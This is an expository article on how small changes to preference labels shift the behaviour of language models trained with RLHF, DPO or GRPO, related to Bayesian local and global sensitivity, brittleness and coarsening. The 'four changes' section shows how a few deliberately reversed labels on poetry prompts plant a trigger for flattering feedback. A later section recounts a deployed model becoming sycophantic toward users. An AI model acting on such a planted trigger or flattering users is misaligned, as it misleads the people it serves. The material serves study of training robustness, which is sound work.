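# How sensitive aligned behaviour is to small changes in preference data

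## How preference data shape a model's behaviour

Preference data consist of records called preference pairs or comparisons, each holding a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response that someone preferred. Developers of large language models use these records after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Training on preferences makes it more likely to do both, a goal usually called alignment. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, count a model as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They add that their procedure aligned a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their hired labellers and the researchers themselves,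 rather than with human values in general.

A different group of annotators would have produced somewhat different preference labels, and so would the same group on a bad day. Sensitivity to preference data is how much the trained model's behaviour changes when these labels change slightly. Several stages of training lie between a label and the model's answer, and each can reduce or amplify the effect of a changed label.

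### One preference pair, from label to policy

Suppose a user pastes in a weak cover letter and asks whether it is any good. The model, which has already had some supervised training on example answers, produces two responses by random sampling. One bluntly says that the letter is vague and the second paragraph should go, while the other flatters the user by saying that the letter is great and ready to send. An annotator reads both and picks the blunt one.

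Many annotation forms offer a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce the grade to a binary label before training, which removes the distinction between a near tie and a strong preference.

The developer next fits a reward model, a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number, the score of a response to a prompt. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ at

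$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, since adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

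$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response. If the blunt answer leads by 2, our pair adds 0.13 to this loss. Had the annotator clicked the wrong button, the same scores would cost 2.13, and training would push to close the gap.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a response's fitted reward score also depends on the distribution of responses that annotators compared. Real choices rarely follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and when they do not, sampling different responses can change the scores even if the annotators' preferences stay the same.

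In the last step the developer trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

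Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to the policy's own answers. A large penalty strength $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small one lets the reward dominate. One reason for the penalty is that the reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data.

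During policy training, annotators' judgements affect the policy only through the reward model, which scores answers that nobody has compared. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank answers to some 33,000 prompts, then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. A judgement about a cover letter can therefore alter how the model comments on a business plan. This lets a limited number of comparisons influence many answers, but it also makes the effects of a changed label hard to confine.

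### Two shortcuts: DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the invention of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does without the separate reward model. The penalised objective has a best policy with a known formula, and one can run the formula backwards: from a policy to the reward for which that policy would be best. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, that reward is $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The prompt term cancels in the Bradley–Terry gap, which leaves a loss on the policy itself:

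$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Training on stored pairs with this loss does not require sampling new responses. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the policy ranks the pair more wrongly. But because the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected response's falls further. Lambert describes runs in which this happens, and probability may then shift to responses that appear in no pair.

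Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the scores and simplifies the reinforcement learning. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a cheaper variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used. For each prompt the policy samples a group of responses with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each response receives the advantage

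$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable, again with a penalty for leaving the reference model. The scores can come from a reward model, which is where preference data enter, or from a program that checks answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses such a program, which gives a response 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. When all scores in a group are equal, the group provides no training signal, a problem *RePO* (2025) tries to fix. But when scores differ even slightly, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference, so a group of two with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 yields the same advantages as one with scores of 0 and 1. If competing answers are almost tied, a tiny change in the reward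 can therefore reverse the direction of a full-sized update.

Developers now combine these methods in many rounds, and preference training is one stage among several. Language models have taken over much of the judging from people, according to Lambert, and the open model Tülu 3, from late 2024, used about a million pairs with largely synthetic labels. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the chosen response came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family, without anyone judging the individual responses. An "annotator" may therefore be a person, a model or a rule. Lambert also reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them, so outsiders can study the human part of the process only partially.

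### Four changes to a hundred comparisons

A preference dataset might contain 100 requests for an opinion on a draft, each with one blunt and one flattering answer. Ten annotators label ten comparisons each, and together they prefer the blunt answer 60 times. If, for simplicity, all blunt answers share one score and all flattering answers share another, the Bradley–Terry fit puts the blunt score ahead by $\log(60/40) = 0.41$.

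Reweighting changes how much some comparisons count without changing any labels. Each comparison is multiplied by a case weight. A weight of 1 keeps the comparison as it is, 2 counts it twice and 0 drops it. Developers reweight whenever they repeat a favoured source or filter out a suspect one. If ten of the 40 comparisons that favoured flattery receive a weight of 2, the tally against flattery narrows from 60–40 to 60–50.

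Random label errors, caused by haste or misreading, reverse some labels regardless of content. The share of reversed labels is the flip rate, $\eta$. At a flip rate of 10%, on average six of the 60 blunt labels turn flattering and four of the 40 flattering labels turn blunt. These flips mostly cancel, so the tally moves only from 60 blunt and 40 flattering to 58 and 42.

Replacing annotators also changes the labels, but in a consistent direction, because the new annotators have different preferences. Suppose two annotators who each chose the blunt answer eight times out of ten leave, their replacements each choose it three times out of ten, and this brings the overall tally to 50 to 50. The labels no longer favour bluntness, even though no annotator made a mistake.

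Entries that someone deliberately inserts or alters to change the model are usually called poisoned data. Reversing five blunt labels moves the tally from 60 to 40 to 55 to 45, whereas random errors at a 5% flip rate would on average move it only to 59 to 41. Each altered label has more effect under tampering because the person chooses which labels to change.

| Change | Blunt : flattering | Score gap | Predicted preference for blunt |
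|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 : 40 | 0.41 | 60% |
| Ten flattering comparisons get weight 2 | 60 : 50 | 0.18 | 55% |
| Flip rate of 10%, on average | 58 : 42 | 0.32 | 58% |
| Two of ten annotators exchanged | 50 : 50 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Five chosen labels reversed | 55 : 45 | 0.20 | 55% |

A tamperer can do more than the tally suggests. Suppose the five reversed comparisons are the only ones about poetry. If a reward model can tell poems from other drafts, it can fit these five comparisons better and better by widening the gap between its scores for flattering and blunt feedback on poems, without limit. In practice, the gap stays finite because poems share parameters with other prompts and reward models are usually trained only briefly. For all other drafts, bluntness still leads by 55 to 40. A word or topic that brings out a behaviour taught by poisoned data is called a trigger, and in this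 example the trigger is poetry.

A small change in scores can cause a large change in answers. Munos and colleagues construct a case with three responses and three types of people. The first type always prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, the third prefers 3 to 2, and each is indifferent about the remaining pairs. If 3,000 annotators include 998 of the first type and 1,001 of each of the others, response 1 has the highest fitted score. If they include 1,002 of the first type and 999 of each of the others, response 2 has the highest score. A policy that simply maximises the reward therefore switches from always giving response 1 to always giving response 2 when only four of the 3,000 annotators are replaced. The example leaves out the penalty, which would make the switch less abrupt, and it requires the groups to be almost equal in size. Munos and colleagues use it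 to argue for a different training target, a game-theoretic equilibrium whose answer probabilities vary smoothly with the mix of people.

### What counts as behaviour

The most common measure of a model's behaviour is its average win rate, which is how often judges prefer its answers to another model's over a broad set of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred InstructGPT, which was trained on preference data, to the original GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of cases. Researchers can also measure the rate of a single trait. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A third option is to examine the answers to one rare kind of prompt, such as a request that contains a trigger.

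Either of these measures can change a lot while the other barely changes. InstructGPT made a large gain in win rate but did not improve significantly on two benchmarks of social bias. The opposite happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, a model then in use in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had become markedly sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the standard evaluations had generally looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the model. Nobody had tracked sycophancy separately before release. The update included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.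 I would be cautious about the exact cause, since several changes were made at once.

Changes in behaviour on rare prompts are even easier to miss. If one prompt in a thousand contains a certain kind of request, completely reversing the model's behaviour on those requests changes the average win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, well within a margin of error of 3 points. A test set of a thousand ordinary prompts would contain about one such request. Ouyang and colleagues had a mild form of this problem, because several of the traits their labellers recorded appeared too rarely for statistically significant comparisons between models. A claim that a model is stable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure and the prompts used.

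### What counts as small

The size of the change also needs a unit. Five comparisons are 5% of our hundred, but only 0.0005% of a dataset of a million. Random errors are naturally measured as a share of the data, because careless annotators make more mistakes the more they label. For tampering, the number of entries is often a more useful measure, since each one takes an attacker some effort. Case weight is the convenient unit for calculus because it can change by arbitrarily small amounts, such as from 1 to 1.01 for a single comparison. Dropping one blunt comparison from the hundred changes its weight from 1 to 0 and lowers the score gap from 0.405 to 0.389.

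Counting altered entries can give a misleading measure of how much preference data has changed. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so one careless ranking can corrupt dozens of entries. The pairs from one ranking overlap so heavily that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them into the dataset as separate observations. The team therefore processed all pairs from a prompt as a single batch. The altered share of the dataset can also mislead if the changes are concentrated in one subject. Five comparisons about poetry would be a negligible fraction of a million pairs, but they could be the only ones about poetry in the reward model's training data.

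## Local and global sensitivity in Bayesian statistics

Bayesian statisticians measured how small changes in inputs affect conclusions decades before anyone trained a language model on preferences. A Bayesian analysis has two main inputs. The prior is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity before seeing the data, and the likelihood gives the probability of the observed data for each possible value of that quantity. The analyst multiplies the two and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. This gives the posterior distribution, which the analyst uses to draw conclusions.

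Suppose annotators prefer a blunt answer to a flattering one in 7 of 10 comparisons, and we want to know whether the true rate $\theta$ at which they prefer bluntness exceeds one half. A flat prior treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, so the posterior is proportional to the likelihood, $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$. The posterior mean is $8/12 = 0.667$, and the posterior probability that $\theta$ exceeds one half is 0.887.

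The likelihood and the prior are both approximations. The likelihood assumes that the ten comparisons are independent and share one rate, and the prior is often a convenient guess. An expert might say only that a quantity is as likely to be positive as negative and has an even chance of lying between −1 and 1. Normal and Cauchy priors can both fit that statement, but the Cauchy has much heavier tails. After a measurement of 1, with a standard error of 1, the normal prior gives a posterior mean of 0.69 and the Cauchy gives 0.52. After a measurement of 10 with the same standard error, they give 6.87 and 9.80, because the Cauchy prior pulls extreme measurements toward zero much less than the normal prior does.

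In *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Berger defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. In *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2018) distinguish sensitivity, which can be calculated, from robustness, which is a judgement that the calculated change is tolerable. Local sensitivity is the rate at which a conclusion changes under a very small change in the inputs, and global sensitivity is the full range the conclusion can take as the inputs vary over a stated set.

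### Local sensitivity is a covariance

Let $g(\theta)$ be the quantity of interest, so that the conclusion is its posterior average $\mathbb{E}[g]$. Let a number $\alpha$ control the change in the inputs, with $\alpha = 0$ for the original analysis. Write $p_0$ for the original posterior and $\rho(\theta,\alpha)$ for the amount that the change adds to the log of prior times likelihood. The altered posterior is

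$$p_\alpha(\theta) = \frac{p_0(\theta)\, e^{\rho(\theta,\alpha)}}{\int p_0(t)\, e^{\rho(t,\alpha)}\, dt}$$

The average of $g$ under $p_\alpha$ is a ratio of two integrals. Differentiating it by the quotient rule and setting $\alpha = 0$, where $\rho = 0$ and the denominator is 1, gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha[g]}{d\alpha}\bigg|_{\alpha=0} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[g\,\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial \alpha}\right] - \mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial \alpha}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g,\; \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \alpha}\right)$$

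where $p$ is prior times likelihood and the covariance is over the original posterior. The only requirement is a mild condition that lets one differentiate inside the integrals. A conclusion is therefore sensitive when the parameter values that the change favours are also the ones with unusually high or low $g$. If the change favours all values equally, or favours them in a way unrelated to $g$, the conclusion stays put.

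Suppose the prior in the example leans slightly towards one half because it is proportional to $\theta^\alpha(1-\theta)^\alpha$. The derivative of its log with respect to $\alpha$ is $\log\theta + \log(1-\theta)$, whose posterior covariance with $\theta$ is −0.028. Moving $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 should therefore lower the posterior mean by about 0.028. The mean actually falls by 0.024, from 0.667 to 0.643.

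Giordano and colleagues trace versions of the formula to 1986 and revive it for fast approximations to large models. The formula is practical because analysts usually already have a few thousand random draws from the posterior, and they can compute a covariance over those draws with almost no extra work, without rerunning the analysis with a different prior.

A derivative has units, which makes it hard to say whether a given value is large. Roos, Martins and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian hierarchical models*, divide the distance between two posteriors by the distance between their priors. A ratio below 1 means that the data have brought the two posteriors closer together than the priors were. In one of their models, the ratio was 0.355 for a component capturing smooth variation between neighbours and 1.568 for a component capturing unstructured noise, so a small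 difference between priors for the noise component led to a larger difference between the posteriors.

### Global sensitivity is a range

A global analysis needs a set of inputs to search. The best-known choice comes from Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*. They keep a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the original prior $\pi_0$ and replace the rest with some other distribution $q$:

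$$\pi = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon\, q$$

The share $\varepsilon$ expresses how far the analyst distrusts the prior. In the widest version, $q$ can be anything at all.

For the probability of a hypothesis $A$, one can find the extremes by hand. Let $L(\theta)$ be the likelihood, $m_0$ its average under the original prior, and $P_0(A)$ the original posterior probability. Bayes' rule gives

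$$P(A \mid \text{data}) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\, m_0\, P_0(A) + \varepsilon \int_A L\, dq}{(1-\varepsilon)\, m_0 + \varepsilon \int L\, dq}$$

This probability is smallest when $q$ puts all its mass on the best-fitting value outside $A$, which adds nothing to the numerator and as much as possible to the denominator. It is largest when $q$ puts all its mass on the best-fitting value inside $A$.

With 7 wins in 10 and $A$ the hypothesis that $\theta > 1/2$, the best-fitting value outside $A$ is 0.5, where the probability of exactly 7 wins is 0.117. The best-fitting value inside is 0.7, where it is 0.267. The average under the flat prior is $1/11 = 0.091$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the lower limit is

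$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0909 \times 0.887}{0.9 \times 0.0909 + 0.1 \times 0.117} = 0.776$$

and the upper limit, by the same route, is 0.915. Someone who distrusts a tenth of the prior can therefore say that the probability lies between 0.776 and 0.915, and nothing sharper.

With 70 wins in 100, the flat prior gives a probability of 0.99997 that the true win rate is above one half, and the range across contaminated priors is 0.9997 to 0.99999. The share of wins is the same as before, but the data are now more than 400 times less likely at a rate of one half than they are on average under the flat prior, so contamination placed at one half has almost no effect.

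### Why more data do not cure errors in the data

The log of the posterior is, up to a constant,

$$\log \pi(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid \theta)$$

The prior contributes one term and the likelihood contributes $n$, so a fixed mistake in the prior has less influence as $n$ grows. But if a fixed share of the observations is wrong, the number of wrong terms grows in proportion to $n$.

Suppose annotators prefer the blunt answer in 49% of comparisons, but someone wrongly records it as the winner in another 3%, making the recorded share 52%. The table compares the conclusions from the true and altered records, using a flat prior for both.

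| Comparisons | True record | Probability that rate exceeds ½ | Altered record | Probability that rate exceeds ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 wins | 0.421 | 52 wins | 0.655 |
| 10,000 | 4,900 wins | 0.023 | 5,200 wins | 0.99997 |

The error moves the estimated rate by three percentage points with either 100 or 10,000 comparisons. But the posterior's standard deviation is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, so the shift is 0.6 standard deviations with 100 comparisons and 6 with 10,000. The error doesn't matter much in the small sample because the posterior is wide, but in the large sample the posterior is tightly concentrated around the wrong rate.

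Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, explain why a small change in the data can greatly change the posterior. With many observations, the posterior is roughly proportional to the prior times $e^{-nD(\theta)}$, where $D(\theta)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of the recorded data to the model with parameter $\theta$. A slight change in the data changes $D$ slightly, but the exponent multiplies that change by $n$. The same holds when the data are correct and the model is slightly wrong. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews results for models with finitely many parameters and finds that the prior's influence declines with sample size, but collecting more data generally does not correct for a wrong likelihood.

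### Where each measure misleads

A derivative gives a linear approximation to the posterior probability, which is accurate only for small amounts of contamination. In the example with 7 wins in 10, contamination at 0.7 raises the probability of $\theta > 1/2$ at an initial rate of 0.332 per unit of $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the approximation gives 0.920, close to the exact value of 0.915. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it gives an impossible probability of 1.053, while the exact value is 0.971.

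Curvature can also mean that the direction with the steepest initial effect is not the worst one. Maroufy and Marriott (2015), in *Local and global robustness in conjugate Bayesian analysis*, drew 15 observations from a normal distribution with mean 1 and started from a normal prior with mean 2. They allowed changes to the prior that left its mean unchanged. Following the direction with the steepest initial effect to the edge of the allowed set moved the posterior mean by 0.56 posterior standard deviations. A search over the whole set found a prior that moved it by 1.2, more than twice as far.

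Vernon and Gosling (2017), in *A Bayesian computer model analysis of Robust Bayesian analyses*, consider local measures clearly inadequate for complex models whose conclusions respond in strongly non-linear ways. They also point out that for global analysis in high dimensions, it is hard even to define a sensible set of inputs without getting vacuous results.

A wide set of priors can produce a wide range of posterior probabilities even in one dimension. For the 4,900 wins in 10,000, the flat prior gives a probability of 0.023 that the rate exceeds one half. Allowing arbitrary contamination of 10% widens this to a range from 0.002 to 0.556. The upper limit comes from a prior that places a tenth of its probability on a single rate just above one half, a belief that few people would hold about annotators. If the contaminating distribution $q$ must instead spread evenly over an interval at least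 0.2 wide, the range shrinks to between 0.015 and 0.035. *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) derives the ranges under a similar restriction, that $q$ may have only one peak. A reported range thus depends on the analyst's choice of set as well as the data, and a wide one is alarming only if the priors that produce its ends are believable.

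Vernon and Gosling propose treating the whole analysis as a function from assumptions to conclusions that is slow to compute. They run it at a limited number of settings, then fit a statistical model, called an emulator, that predicts the conclusion at all other settings, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The emulator gives both slopes and ranges, but only for assumptions that someone has thought to write as adjustable numbers.

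### Perturbing the likelihood

Most of this literature studies changes to the prior, although errors in the likelihood persist as data accumulate. In *Likelihood distortion and Bayesian local robustness*, Di Noia, Ruggeri and Mira (2026) attribute this focus to the mathematical difficulty of perturbing the likelihood and a habit of regarding the likelihood as the more objective choice. Jewson notes that two different models often have no parameters in common, so their posteriors cannot be compared directly, although their predictions can.

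Di Noia and colleagues get round the difficulty by bending the model's cumulative distribution function $F$, which gives the probability of a value at or below $x$. They replace $F$ with $h_\alpha(F)$, where $h_\alpha$ is a smooth increasing function from 0 to 1 and leaves $F$ unchanged at a starting value $\alpha_0$. The density of each observation then acquires a factor $h_\alpha'(F(x_i \mid \theta))$, and local sensitivity is again a posterior covariance:

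$$\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g(\theta),\; \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial}{\partial\alpha} \log h'_\alpha\big(F(x_i \mid \theta)\big)\bigg|_{\alpha=\alpha_0}\right)$$

Because the covariance is over the original posterior, existing draws are enough to compute it.

One of their examples shows why such errors persist as data accumulate. Suppose the data are waiting times from an exponential distribution with rate $\theta$, and the distortion changes the rate to $\alpha\theta$, making short waits more likely. With a gamma prior, the posterior mean of $\theta$ becomes $(a+n)/(b+\alpha\sum x_i)$, where $a$ and $b$ are set by the prior. Once the waiting times add up to much more than $b$, raising $\alpha$ by 1% lowers the estimate by about 1%, whether there are a thousand observations or a million.

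Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find the same split in decision problems. They separately measure how much the worst small change to the posterior and the worst small change to the likelihood can raise a decision's expected cost. Sensitivity to the posterior vanishes as learning removes uncertainty about the parameters, but sensitivity to the likelihood remains. A decision-maker who wants protection against changes to the likelihood therefore has to accept a somewhat higher expected cost under the original model.

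One can also change the rule for combining the inputs. Jewson describes the posterior as the distribution that minimises the average of $-\log p(x \mid \theta)$ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. The policy objective has the same form, with the reference model in place of the prior. The term $-\log p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so a single observation to which the model assigns a probability near zero can dominate the result. Replacing it with a loss that grows more slowly limits the influence of outliers but makes inference somewhat less efficient when the model is correct.

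### Brittleness

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, applied global analysis to all models within a small distance of an original model. They measured distance by total variation, the largest difference in the probabilities that two models assign to any event, and considered continuous data measured with finite precision. However small this distance is, if the measurements are precise enough, the posterior values from these models span the full range possible under the original model. This is true for any number of data points, so two analysts with almost identical models and identical data can reach opposite conclusions.

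Their simplest example has one data point, at 0.5, and a model on the interval from 0 to 1 whose parameter $\theta$ shifts probability towards one end or the other. Under this model, the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. A second model is the same except that, when $\theta$ is below 0.999, the density drops to a billionth of its original height in a very narrow gap around 0.5. The two models assign almost the same probabilities, since the gap holds hardly any probability. But the data point lies in the gap, so it is extremely unlikely unless $\theta$ is at least 0.999, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1. The poetry example in the previous section has a similar structure, with a large change confined to a rare kind of prompt.

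One objection is that an adversary has placed the gap exactly where the data fell. Owhadi and colleagues reply that global analysis always selects its worst cases after the data are seen, so the objection would rule out the whole method. Another objection is that the altered model makes the observed data absurdly improbable. To address this, they required every model to give the data a probability within a factor $c$ of a common reference value. In a problem where the highest possible prior estimate was 0.5, the highest posterior estimate stayed at 0.5 for $c = 1$, rose to 0.8 for $c = 2$ and reached 0.99 for $c = 10$. At $c = 1$ the analysis is perfectly stable, but it cannot learn anything because all models give the data the same probability, so learning from data requires some sensitivity.

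How worrying this is depends on the kind of problem. With finitely many possible outcomes, such as blunt or flattering, Bayesian inference is robust, because no outcome is so improbable that a tiny gap could exceed its probability. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) also exempts sets of priors with finitely many adjustable parameters. Brittleness appears when the analyst fixes finitely many features of the prior and leaves all the others free. Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, likewise stresses that the result depends on the class of priors and on how one measures robustness. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, was more concerned and considered the challenge unanswered.

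Part of the answer comes from measuring distance differently. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) proves that, near any analysis, the posterior moves by at most a constant times the change in the log-likelihood. By that measure the gap is a huge change, since it lowers the log-likelihood of the observed point by about 21 for 99.9% of parameter values. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) adds lower bounds on how far the posterior moves. The danger remains, because the constant in the 2019 theorem grows as the posterior concentrates, which makes confident conclusions the most sensitive.

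### Coarsened posteriors

Owhadi and colleagues suspected that robust inference calls for coarser models. Miller and Dunson coarsen the data instead. An ordinary posterior conditions on the recorded data being exactly right. Theirs conditions on the recorded data being close to the ideal data that the model describes, with closeness measured by relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the allowed distance is uncertain and follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$, the result is approximately

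$$\pi(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \theta)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta = \frac{1}{1+n/\alpha}$$

The analysis proceeds as if the sample size were $n\zeta$, which never exceeds $\alpha$. Beyond that point, more data no longer increase confidence.

Miller and Dunson test whether a coin is fair when recording errors might shift the share of heads by about 0.02, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1250$. Half of the prior probability goes to a fair coin and half to a coin with an unknown rate. Suppose 100,000 flips give 51% heads. By their formulas, the ordinary posterior gives a fair coin a probability of about 5 in 10 million, and the coarsened posterior gives it 0.96. With 56% heads, far outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability drops to 0.004. The method is thus insensitive to small discrepancies but still responds to large ones. In the example of 10,000 comparisons above, altering the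 record moved the probability from 0.023 to 0.99997. With coarsening at the same $\alpha$, the same alteration would move it only from 0.25 to 0.91.

A regression experiment gave similar results. The true relationship was slightly curved, but the model assumed a straight line. With 10,000 observations, the ordinary 95% intervals for three of the six coefficients lay far from the true values, whereas all six coarsened intervals contained the true values. Miller and Dunson chose the tolerance using their knowledge of the truth, which an analyst with real data lacks. Some of the coarsened intervals were also much wider than necessary.

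Coarsening only partly answers the brittleness results, which concern changes to the model while the data stay fixed. Miller and Dunson prove that the coarsened posterior changes continuously with the distribution of the data when the model is fixed. With a single observation and $\alpha = 1250$, the exponent $\zeta$ is 0.9992, so the approximate formula would barely reduce the effect of the gap in the example. Conditioning on a neighbourhood wider than the gap would help, because the gap hardly changes the model's probability for the whole neighbourhood. *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017) left open whether coarsening yields robust inferences in general. In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026) found that coarsening works well in many scenarios but can fail in simple ones.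 They also object that it lacks formal guarantees of correctness and can require dozens of lengthy computations to set the tolerance.

### Case weights

Robust Bayesian analysis mostly perturbs assumptions. A separate tradition perturbs the data, for instance with the jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time and records how the estimate moves. Case weights, introduced in the previous section, connect the two. If observation $i$ has weight $w_i$, the log of the posterior becomes, up to a constant,

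$$\log \pi(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log p(x_i \mid \theta)$$

Changing a weight is formally a change in the likelihood, so the covariance formula applies, and the derivative of the log with respect to $w_i$ is just $\log p(x_i \mid \theta)$:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[g]}{dw_i}\bigg|_{w=1} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(g(\theta),\; \log p(x_i \mid \theta)\big)$$

With 7 wins in 10, the covariance between $\theta$ and $\log\theta$ is 0.028, and the covariance between $\theta$ and $\log(1-\theta)$ is −0.056. Each loss affects the posterior mean about twice as much as each win, because losses are rarer. Dropping a loss should raise the mean by about 0.056, and the exact rise is 0.061, from 0.667 to 0.727. *Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025) uses the same weights to measure how much the whole posterior moves. For a weight close to 1, the movement is proportional to $(w_i-1)^2$ times the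 posterior variance of $\log p(x_i \mid \theta)$. That variance is 0.197 for a loss and 0.046 for a win, so a loss has about four times the influence by this measure.

An analyst can also use these derivatives to estimate how much the result would vary across repeated samples. In *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, Giordano and Broderick (2023) do this with a single set of posterior draws. The bootstrap, a standard alternative, requires a new posterior for each of many resampled datasets. The jackknife estimate remains meaningful when the model is wrong, while the ordinary posterior variance may not.

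Coarsening fits the same notation, since raising the likelihood to the power $\zeta$ gives every observation the weight $\zeta$. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) lets the weights differ, so that observations that fit the model badly can count for less. For large samples, this re-weighting approximately maximises a coarsened likelihood based on total variation.

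Weights can be used for global as well as local analysis, by finding the range of a conclusion over all weightings that drop at most a given number of observations, rather than differentiating at 1. With 7 wins in 10 and at most one observation dropped, the probability that the rate exceeds one half ranges from 0.828 to 0.945. This range is easy to find because all wins are interchangeable. When every observation is different, there are over 75 million ways to drop five out of a hundred, so methods for finding the subset whose removal changes the conclusion most use the derivatives to narrow the search.

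## How a changed comparison moves the learned reward

A reward model's scores are estimated from comparisons, so the sensitivity measures of Bayesian statistics apply to them too. In the simplest case, every response has its own score and responses share no parameters. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) collects the scores in a vector $\theta$ and represents each comparison by a vector $x_t$ with 1 for one response, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere. If the winner gets the 1, then $x_t^\top\theta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's, and $p_t = \sigma(x_t^\top\theta)$ is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the recorded choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes fitting the scores as logistic regression on score differences. Only these differences affect the probabilities, so one can require the scores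 to sum to zero.

### The derivative of a score

With a case weight $w_t$ on each comparison, the fitted scores minimise $-\sum_t w_t \log \sigma(x_t^\top\theta)$. At the minimum the slope is zero:

$$\sum_t w_t\,(1-p_t)\,x_t = 0$$

The factor $1-p_t$ is the residual, the probability that the model gives to the choice the annotator did not make. If one weight changes slightly, the scores have to move until the sum is zero again. Differentiating the equation shows how far:

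$$\frac{d\theta}{dw_t} = H^{-1}(1-p_t)\,x_t, \qquad H = \sum_s w_s\, p_s(1-p_s)\, x_s x_s^\top$$

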